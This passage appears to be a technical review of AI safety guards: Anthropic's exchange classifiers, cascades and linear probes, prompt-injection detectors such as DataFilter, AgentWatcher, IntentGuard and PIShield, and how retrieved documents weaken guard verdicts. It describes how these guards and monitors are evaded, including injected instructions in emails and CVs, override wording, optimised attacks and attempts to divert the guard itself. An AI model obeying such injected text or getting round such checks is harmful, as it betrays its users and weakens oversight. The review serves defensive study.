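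A stricter threshold does not explain the result, because Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On Anthropic's traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers. Refusing about half as often with no sign of weaker protection is useful in itself, though the measurements come from different periods and different guarded models.

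The cleanest test would run the same classifier twice over the same recorded exchanges, once with the request hidden. Comparing the errors from the two runs would measure how much the request contributes. Without that test, the case for the exchange classifier rests mainly on the argument that some responses can't be judged without their request, which the old output classifier never received.

Human red-teaming may also be a poor measure of how secure any of these systems is. In an October 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic reported that an automated system had attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions from earlier bounty programmes. It matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, taking one or two days for each, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. A classifier can therefore have weaknesses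 that human testers rarely find but a better search would.

### A first stage that escalates suspicious exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues offset the extra computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a larger one. The first was about a third the size of the second, which they fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Both classifiers read the exchange, and the first escalated about 10% of traffic.

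If the first stage flags a harmless chemistry question, it escalates the exchange to the second stage. This second check uses some computing power, but the user probably notices nothing. The designers can therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, which lets it catch more of the harmful exchanges.

The cascade used less compute than the single exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage model and a faster implementation would have given a factor of 3 on their own, so adding the first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as with the single exchange classifier.

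Search engines save computation in the same way by retrieving a shortlist of documents and then reranking it. But a search engine usually shortlists a fixed number of documents for each query, while a cascade escalates any exchange that scores above a threshold and may escalate none for hours. Anthropic's first stage can also detect a relation between the request and response because it reads them together, unlike the bi-encoder usually used in search, which encodes the query and document separately.

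In both pipelines, a relation missed by the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 98% of those, the system catches 93%, and a perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%. A topic filter would therefore be a risky first stage, because it would miss exchanges whose danger appears only when the two sides are combined. A small encoder like GLiNER Guard, which was weak at judging responses, might also be risky.

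### Linear probes on the guarded model

The lighter first-stage model still used most of the compute. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first stage uses about 0.33 units on every exchange. The second stage sees only a tenth of the traffic, so it adds an average of 0.1 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save little, so the next saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

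Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. Activations are the vectors that a language model computes for each token as it works, and a linear probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. For token *t*, the probe computes

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ contains the guarded model's activations from all its layers, W and b are the learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. The guarded model computes these activations anyway in order to reply. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

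A linear probe can make a relational judgment because the guarded model has already combined the request and the reply in the activations the probe receives. The model attends to the request as it generates the reply, so the activations at each token of the reply reflect the whole conversation up to that point. Like several of the guards described earlier, the probe is a linear classifier applied to a joint reading of both texts.

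Training a probe to work during generation is harder than training it to judge finished exchanges, because each training label covers a whole exchange while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that paragraph, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

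Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position *t* in the training loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. If the harmless opening of a harmful exchange scores −3 and a later passage scores +3, the later passage gets about 400 times the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the exchange is labelled harmful. In a harmless exchange, the most confident false alarm gets the heaviest penalty.

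Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts it had not used in training. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, which was better than the small first-stage model and almost as good as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because the two made fairly different errors.

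This averaging is not separate scoring, because both scores come from the whole exchange.

The test cut every conversation to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the probe works on longer ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One cause is averaging over the whole text. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, close to that of a harmless prompt. They got better results with probes that take the highest score of any single token or short stretch of tokens. Anthropic's probe uses a running average of recent tokens, which should avoid much of this dilution.

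The Google DeepMind cascade uses two thresholds. It allows a prompt with a very low probe score, flags one with a very high score and sends the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on inputs, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so their results are stronger evidence that probes save money than that they can relate a response to its request. They also found that their methods did little against attackers who adapted to the probe. Anthropic is more optimistic and considers a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output.

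### The deployed cascade

In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares all four systems, with the computing cost of the separate classifiers set to 100:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production queries refused |
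|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

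The three systems that read the exchange together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, they would do at least this well only about 4% of the time. This pooled comparison is stronger evidence that the newer systems are safer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading any better, because Cunningham and colleagues also changed the classifiers, the guarded models, half of the target questions and the rewards.

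The flag rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting in December 2025. Some flagged queries may have been harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But that older figure was an increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, and was not statistically significant. On the measure in the table, the new system refused about a third less often than the separate classifiers and slightly more often than the exchange classifier.

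An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate among people who work near a forbidden topic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on that later model by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic has since added a check in which the guarded model itself judges the exchange. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then writes a brief assessment of the conversation, covering the kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the case. The conversation is already in the model's cache, so the check only requires processing the short instruction and generating a few tokens of output.

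At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may miss some relations between request and response. The assessment is better suited to finding patterns of misuse for later review than to blocking replies, because it arrives only after Claude has responded and a 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

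## Prompt injection: text that is an attack only relative to the user's task

An assistant that reads email, web pages or files for its user takes in text that strangers may have written. Prompt injection is text in such data that tries to make the assistant follow someone other than its user or operator. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a job candidate whose CV tells any AI system that reads it to recommend the candidate. To detect prompt injection, a guard has to judge a document, and it may also need to see the user's task.

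### One sentence in an email

Suppose a colleague named Alice emails the user, "Please forward the attached budget to Dana." If the user asked for a summary of their email, the sentence is harmless content, and the assistant should mention Alice's request without forwarding anything. If the user said "do what Alice's email asks", the same sentence is a legitimate instruction. If a stranger sent the sentence instead, hoping an assistant would obey it, it is an injection.

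Now suppose Alice and Bob each send the user this sentence. Whether the assistant may act on it depends on the pairing:

| | Email from Alice | Email from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| "Do what Alice's email asks" | act | don't act |
| "Do what Bob's email asks" | don't act | act |

This is the same pattern as in the tutor and pharmacy examples, so scoring the task and the email separately gets at most three of the four combinations of task and email right. A detector that reads only the email gets exactly two right, because it gives each email the same verdict under both tasks.

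Researchers disagree about how to treat legitimate instructions in emails and tool outputs. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) sorts inputs by whether they contain an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that supports it, or no instruction. Its example of a supporting instruction is advice from a grammar tool to a writing assistant, such as "use active voice for clarity." *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) suggests a rule under which instructions in an email are harmless if the user asked the assistant to read it. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang et al., 2025) treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. It argues that the only secure way to let an assistant work through a to-do list in an email is for the user to mark that email as trusted.

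Kang and colleagues make a reasonable point, because anyone can sign an email "Alice". But the same email can get different labels under different definitions, so a false positive rate measured under one definition is weak evidence of performance under another.

The operator's purpose can matter as much as the user's task. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a security agent may properly analyse a text containing an injection, while an AI travel agent should not follow the injected instructions.

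### Detectors that read only the text

Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier, and PIGuard read only the untrusted text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version of PIGuard. Its encoder reads up to 512 tokens and labels them "benign" or "injection". Li and Liu trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections.

The researchers wanted to reduce over-defence, their term for flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore". They built a test called NotInject to measure it. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

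| Guard | NotInject prompts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

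The first Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the NotInject prompts. It also flagged 73% of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only some of its false positives. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the NotInject prompts, but that result isn't much more useful, because every prompt in the set is harmless and a guard that never flags anything would score 100%. ShieldGemma flagged none of them in *Safety Reconstructed*. Like Llama Guard, it looks mainly for harmful content, so its score doesn't show that it can recognise an injection.

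Li and Liu reduced over-defence by changing the training data. After ordinary training, they gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with the new texts included. The retrained detector passed 87% of NotInject prompts, up from 64%, and caught 77% of attacks, up from 76%.

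The detector received the same kind of input before and after, so most of these false alarms came from its training. Asking whether to ignore a warning in your code is harmless whatever the assistant's task is, just as COGNIT-Guard's lawful questions were lawful despite their alarming words. The detector could have classified such questions correctly without the user's task as input.

Training also accounts for many missed attacks. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested InjecGuard on eight sets of attacks. InjecGuard missed none in TaskTracker, a collection that Li and Liu had drawn on to train it, but missed at least 98% in three sets that Zou and colleagues built from common question-and-answer data.

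Prompt Guard 2 makes nearly the opposite errors from its predecessor. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs in any field but missed 70–100% of the conflicting instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a likely reason when they used it to protect an agent running on GPT-4o. On InjecAgent, a test that puts injections into the output of tools, they compared plainly worded injections with the same injections preceded by a sentence telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions:

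| Defence | Plain injections that succeeded | Injections with override wording that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 33.8% | 0.1% |
| DataFilter | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 stops almost everything that announces itself as an attack and almost nothing that doesn't.

More training can't teach a text-only detector to avoid both false alarms and missed injections, because the detector doesn't see the user's task. A detector trained to flag plain instructions will also flag the grammar tool's advice, while one that lets the advice through will miss an injection written in the same style. Jia and colleagues note that older injection tests contain few supporting instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction can look nearly perfect on them.

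### DataFilter

Wang, Chen and colleagues built DataFilter, an 8-billion-parameter language model that is meant to return untrusted text unchanged except for the removal of any injection, so the assistant can carry on with the user's task. Its input is a set of general directions for filtering, followed by the user's instruction, a separator and the untrusted text. Because its input includes the task, the filter can in principle keep the items of a to-do list that the user asked about, which a rule against all imperative sentences would delete.

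Wang, Chen and colleagues made training examples from 19,000 pairs of an instruction and some data, taken from a public collection. They inserted another pair's instruction and data at the start, the end or a random point of the original data, and trained the filter to reproduce only the original data. They also included every pair unaltered, so the filter would learn to copy harmless data in full.

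On AgentDojo, which simulates agents that use email, banking and travel tools, no attack style succeeded more than 1.2% of the time against DataFilter. The highest success rate was 42.5% without a defence and 35.7% with Prompt Guard 2. DataFilter lowered the assistants' performance on ordinary work by about one percentage point, averaged over two benchmarks.

These results show that DataFilter removes injections well, but not that it uses the task to decide what to remove. The inserted instructions come from unrelated examples, so they usually clash with the surrounding text as well as with the task, and the filter could learn to remove whatever looks out of place. As with LPG, the training data lacks pairs in which the same sentence in the same document is kept under one task and removed under another. Such pairs would force the model to use the relation between the sentence and the task.

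Another difficulty is that DataFilter filters structured data one field at a time. Tools often return results as named fields, and filtering each one separately keeps the structure valid. In an email from Alice, the sender's address and the message would be in different fields, so when the filter reads "Please forward the attached budget to Dana", it may have the user's task but not the sender's address.

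Relevance to the task also doesn't show that the user has authorised an instruction. The candidate's instruction in the CV concerns what the user asked about, but the user never authorised the candidate to write the assessment. Zou and colleagues similarly object that detectors that look for a change of task may miss an injection that asks for a wrong answer to the user's own question.

### AgentWatcher and AlignmentCheck

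AgentWatcher waits until the agent proposes an action, which gives it a third thing to compare:

1. A language model reads the user's task, the untrusted text and the proposed action, and the software measures how much attention the action's tokens pay to each part of the text.
2. The software keeps the passages around the highest values, since these probably influenced the action most.
3. A second model, the monitor, reads those passages with the task, the action and a list of written rules. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs for the task.
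4. The monitor writes a short explanation and a verdict. If it finds an injection, it also quotes the injected text, and the system can halt the agent.

Selecting passages matters for long documents. Wang, Zou and colleagues hid plain injections in government reports that a model had to summarise. Without a defence, 86% of the injections succeeded, compared with 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher.

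The next table gives their results for AgentDojo and for WASP, a test of agents that browse the web. They measured task completion without attacks:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | WASP: tasks completed | WASP: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% |
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6–8% | 8% | 13% |
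| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73% | 5–7% | 99% | 4% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 0–1% | 99% | 2% |

PIGuard barely interfered with the agents in AgentDojo but blocked nearly all harmless web tasks, while Prompt Guard did the reverse. An operator therefore can't assume that a text-only detector with few false alarms in one application will have few in another.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the user's task. gpt-oss-safeguard performs nearly as well as AgentWatcher, and both use far larger models than PIGuard and write out their reasoning. Rerunning AgentWatcher's monitor with the task hidden would show how much the task contributes.

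Copty and colleagues come closer to this comparison, but they varied the description of the agent's purpose, not the user's task. They tested their detector on more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, where the state of the simulated environment shows whether an attack worked. Its AUROC was 0.843 without context, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration, and 0.949 with a structured profile of the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. A list of permitted intents similarly helped Uber's classifier.

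AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, scored 0.909 on the same runs. It audits the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has diverted the agent from the user's request. Because it compares behaviour with the request, it can catch an injection that has no suspicious wording. But it has nothing to audit until the agent has begun to reason or act, so to prevent harm, an operator has to run it before each action takes effect.

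### IntentGuard

Kang and colleagues start from the observation that an injection does no harm if the model ignores it. A professor's directions for submitting homework look like instructions to a text-only detector, but an assistant that is only summarising the email has no reason to submit anything. Their system, IntentGuard, therefore checks which instructions the protected model plans to follow:

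1. The software writes the opening of the model's reasoning, which leads the model to list every instruction it needs to follow. When the model reaches the end of its reasoning, the software makes it revise the list.
2. For each instruction on the list, the software searches the input for the passage with the most similar words.
3. If that passage comes from an untrusted source, the system asks the user for confirmation, or hides the passage and runs the model again.

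The model generates the list in the same run as its answer, so the check adds only a few tokens. Because the model also has the user's task in its context at that point, IntentGuard uses the relation between task and document without a separate guard to judge it.

The check determines only where an instruction came from, not whether it is legitimate. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the assistant lists the email's request to forward the budget. The software traces that request to an untrusted email and asks the user whether to proceed, which the user can approve with one click. In the mode that hides passages, however, the assistant would lose the instruction it needs.

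Kang and colleagues report no false positives on harmless tasks. They also tested attacks that another language model had repeatedly revised to get past the defence. On a web-browsing test, these attacks succeeded every time against an unprotected Qwen3-32B and 8.5% of the time against the protected one. The defence can still fail if the model follows an instruction it didn't list, or lists it in words too different for the search to match.

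### PIShield reads internal vectors but not the task

PIShield also uses a language model's internal state. Zou and colleagues give the untrusted text to Llama-3.1-8B, take the vector at the last token from one of the middle layers, and use a linear classifier to label the text as clean or contaminated. This is a linear probe like the one in Anthropic's cascade, but PIShield's model receives only the document, with a generic system prompt in place of the user's task. It has the same information as PIGuard, so it can't tell whether an instruction in the document matches what the user asked for.

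Zou and colleagues say PIShield detects whether a text contains an instruction. In their tests, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, while PIGuard wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 70%. So a text-only detector can catch plainly worded injections. But the clean texts were mostly reference passages and other task data, so the 0.5% doesn't measure how often PIShield would flag a helpful instruction.

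A model's internal signals can include information about the task. AlignSentinel, a detector by Jia and colleagues, uses the attention between each input token and each token of the instruction that governs the input. A small network converts each token pair's attention weights into a vector, averages the vectors and picks one of the three classes. The detector made almost no errors in any of the eight fields tested.

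Part of that test may be easier than it looks. After training on the same data, an older classifier, which Jia and colleagues describe as judging only whether an input is malicious, wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless tool outputs and missed at most 17% of the injections. The wording of the injections must often have been enough to recognise them. The classifier did worse on user messages that supported or contradicted limits in the system prompt, where one would expect a detector to need both the message and the prompt. It wrongly flagged up to 25% of harmless messages and missed up to 72% of conflicting ones, depending on the field.

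### Detecting an attack or detecting that it worked

An injection can be present without having any effect. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an October study from the security company Operant AI, Gupta and Tembey (2026) gave 2,000 injections to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and had a language model judge whether each response materially followed the injected instruction. Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569. Gupta and Tembey then measured how well five internal signals distinguished the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and how well they distinguished the unsuccessful attacks from the same prompts.

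The five signals read different things. PIShield's probe detects contaminated input. The J-lens translates internal vectors into words that the model may be about to use, such as "injection". The exposure probe predicts whether the agent has encountered an injection. The role signal measures how closely the model's vectors for untrusted text resemble those for a system message. Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved away from the trusted instruction. The table gives AUROC:

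| Signal | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role signal | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have the same overall AUROC, 0.79, but make opposite errors. PIShield is good at recognising attacks that fail but only somewhat better than guessing on those that work. This may be because Qwen resists the attacks it represents most clearly as attacks, though the successful attacks may also have had less obvious wording.

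Attention Tracker's results have a more direct explanation. To follow an injected instruction, the model has to use the injected text when it forms its response, and the shift of attention measures something close to that use. Training to detect whether an injection is present doesn't fully explain the division between the signals, because the exposure probe's training labels also record presence, yet it did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to a common format, giving PIShield the trusted task along with the document, so these figures can't be used to rank the original systems.

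A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B that covered 634 turns where the agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

An operator who wants to know which websites are attacking its agents needs a detector that flags injections even when they fail. For deciding whether to interrupt a task, a signal that the model is following the injection is more useful and should cause fewer needless stops. Neither signal shows whether the user wanted the model to follow the text. For example, an assistant that forwards the budget because the user told it to do what Alice asks is also following an instruction in the data.

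### The Tensor Trust audit and the case for text-only detectors

Text-only detectors remain attractive because they are fast and easy to install. InjecGuard took 15 milliseconds, about a five-hundredth of the time GPT-4o took. Text-only detectors also don't need access to an application's prompts, so one provider can serve many applications. Their verdicts don't depend on the task, so an operator can scan a document when it enters a database and store the result, whereas a task-aware guard has to read the document again for each new task.

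They can also be very accurate on blatant attacks. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026), Delaunay tested five open decision models of the Jev type on 250 short messages. Half were attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to extract a secret from another player's AI system or take control of it. The other half were harmless, including 50 that used words such as "password" and "override". The models were given each message and asked whether it was an injection attempt, but they were not given an operator's rules, so this tested text-only detection.

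| Model | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1, 0.8 billion parameters | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.933 | 19 ms |
| Tev1, 4 billion | 70.4% | 0% | 0.996 | 48 ms |
| Nimble, 9 billion | 69.6% | 0% | 0.988 | 286 ms |
| Clef-Flash, 9 billion | 80.0% | 0% | 0.996 | 60 ms |
| Clef, 27 billion | 95.2% | 0% | 0.998 | 828 ms |

The smallest model missed most attacks mostly because the threshold was too high. At the default of 0.5, it caught only 12 of the 125 attacks, even though it usually scored an attack above a harmless message. The 4-billion-parameter model ranked the messages almost perfectly and still missed 30% of the attacks. Operators should therefore choose the threshold using their own data before deciding that they need a larger model.

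Delaunay's test produced no false alarms on 125 harmless messages, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.9%. At that rate, if one message in 1,000 is an attack, there would be about 29 false alarms for every attack. The harmless messages are also clearly harmless from their text alone, and the test has no case like Alice's email, where the same words need different verdicts under different tasks.

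Text-only detectors are therefore reasonable for removing obvious attacks before a check that uses more compute. But they are poor at choosing which documents should get that check, because a plainly worded injection may not raise their score at all.

### When the detector reads the attack

Reading more context makes a guard less secure. If a guard reads untrusted text beside its own instructions, an attacker can write text to manipulate it, just as they can with the assistant it protects. DataSentinel, a detector that Wang, Chen and colleagues used for comparison, uses this weakness to detect injected instructions. Its developers trained a language model to be easily diverted. The system tells this model to repeat a short code and then shows it the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text probably contains an instruction.

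The method has not worked reliably. On InjecAgent, DataSentinel only reduced the success rate of injections with override wording from 38.6% to 37.0%. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it caught every attack hidden in long documents, but it also flagged every clean document of that length.

The damage a diverted guard can do depends on its output. An encoder such as PIGuard can only return the wrong label, although an attacker can still search for wording that produces it. DataFilter writes the text the assistant will read, so a successful attack could make it pass on the injection or remove facts the user needs. AgentWatcher's monitor reads only selected passages, which gives an attacker less text with which to persuade it, but those passages are also the most likely to contain the attack.

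Tests of this risk give mixed evidence. Zou and colleagues report that PIShield held up against attackers with full access to both the model and the classifier. Jia and colleagues found that attacks optimised against AlignSentinel evaded it slightly more often but became much less effective at controlling the assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test optimised attacks and acknowledge that the strongest known ones can break every existing defence.

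Copty and colleagues describe MELON, which detects attacks without asking a model to judge the text. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. If the agent forwards the budget with or without a request to act on Alice's email, the email must be directing it. MELON thus applies the test for a relational judgment to the agent's behaviour. The second run takes far longer than the 15 milliseconds a small classifier needs.

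## Retrieved documents: how irrelevant context changes a joint guard's verdict

Reading more text can make a guard less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If a guard reads the whole prompt, these documents can change its verdict even when they have no bearing on whether the question is harmful. For example, a guard might judge a request for help building a pipe bomb differently when the prompt also includes a Wikipedia article on plumbing, though the request is just as dangerous.

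Irrelevant documents can change a joint guard's verdict because a token's attention weights sum to 1, so added text always takes some weight from the rest. Suppose the token where the guard forms its verdict gives a raw attention score of 2 to each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request, and 0 to each of 30 tokens of fixed instructions. The request then gets 20e²/(20e² + 30), or 83% of the weight. Adding five documents with 1,250 tokens in total, all scoring 0, cuts its share to 10%. If the guard had been trained to give the request's tokens a score of 8, they would keep 98% of the weight even with the documents added. Training therefore determines how much irrelevant text affects the verdict.

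A guard that encodes the request separately from the documents avoids this problem, because the request's vector stays the same whatever the documents contain.

### Adding Wikipedia passages to harmful queries

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which the researchers instructed to act as guards. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, they used a keyword search to pick five passages of at least 1,000 characters from English Wikipedia, then placed them before the query using a standard template.

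As input guards, the models judged each query with and without the passages. To test them as output guards, She and colleagues had eight language models write 54,179 responses to the queries with passages. Each guard then judged the same response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and passages. The flip rate is the share of items whose two verdicts differ.

| | Input guards | Output guards |
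|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% (of 150 checked by hand) |

Random variation between runs would split the input guards' flips about evenly between the two directions, so the 72% shows that the passages made these guards worse at recognising harmful queries. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were from right to wrong, so the passages raised its miss rate on harmful queries by roughly 19 percentage points.

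An output guard may have more reason to change its verdict when passages are added, because the models used those passages to write their responses. A passage may clarify what a vague phrase in the response refers to. In the hand-checked sample, 20 of Llama Guard 3's 30 flips corrected a wrong verdict.

A guard's stability on inputs is a poor predictor of its stability on outputs. Gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input guard and the least stable output guard. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs.

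### How many passages, and how relevant

A single passage caused most of the flips. As an output guard, gpt-oss-20B had a flip rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points as the number of passages grew. Among input guards, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages, which barely affected three of the five. She et al. conclude that the number of passages has a minor effect.

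But the flip rate counts new errors and corrections alike. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful queries were from right to wrong, so new errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, 95% were. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. Adding passages therefore did make these two guards miss more harmful queries.

She and her colleagues also replaced the relevant passages with five random ones. This lowered the flip rate of four output guards by 1.4 to 2.6 points, perhaps because a passage on the same subject is harder to ignore. Among five guards judging inputs, random passages caused fewer flips for three and more for two. Most flips therefore don't depend on the passages being relevant. Retrieving passages with a bi-encoder instead of keyword search also reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them.

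### Why the verdicts drift towards "safe"

The next test used 1,569 safe but risky-looking queries from XSTest and OR-Bench. With five passages, the input guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of them. Only a third of these changes made a correct verdict wrong, and the rest corrected false alarms.

Harmless passages pushed input guards towards "safe" on both kinds of query, which made them more accurate on safe queries and less accurate on harmful ones. She et al. suggest that guards may associate informative, encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they may become uncertain when the input is more complicated and default to "safe". The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

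The drift is much weaker for output guards. She et al. checked 200 output flips by hand, covering both harmful and safe queries, and found that 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on harmful texts placed among harmless Wikipedia passages. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts when the whole input was about 250 words long and 25% when it was about 32,000. When repeated copies of the harmful text filled the same lengths instead, the catch rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmless text rather than the length.

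In the six guards they examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five, and the guards' scores for "unsafe" fell relative to "safe". This suggests another explanation, that harmless text can change the verdict just by drawing attention away from the evidence of harm, even if the guard doesn't treat it as evidence of safety. But this can't fully explain the results of She and colleagues, because in most of their guards one passage flipped nearly as many verdicts as ten did.

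### Reasoning, instructions and leaving the documents out

She et al. tried two remedies, one of which was to have gpt-oss-120B reason for longer. This lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. They excluded the smaller gpt-oss model because it often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

Telling the guards to ignore any retrieved passages reduced the flips of three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But the passages still changed some verdicts, and for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were from right to wrong.

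Chen and colleagues changed the attention calculation. They identified the attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) that focus most on harmful text and divided those heads' raw scores by a number below 1. In the earlier example, dividing by 0.5 raises the request's score from 2 to 4 and its share of the weight from 10% to 46%. With settings chosen for each guard and input length, the method raised the average F1 of six guards from 65% to 76% without retraining.

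A simpler remedy is to leave the documents out of the guard's input. The application adds the documents itself, so it can send the guard only the user's query. But a guard has to read a document to find an injection in it or check a response against it. An operator who also needs those checks could use two guards and give the documents to only one.

### UniGuard: the same case in five formats

Training can also teach a guard to give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. *UniGuard*, by Pham and colleagues, rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. It then used the resulting 8,482 examples to train a guard with 0.6 billion parameters.

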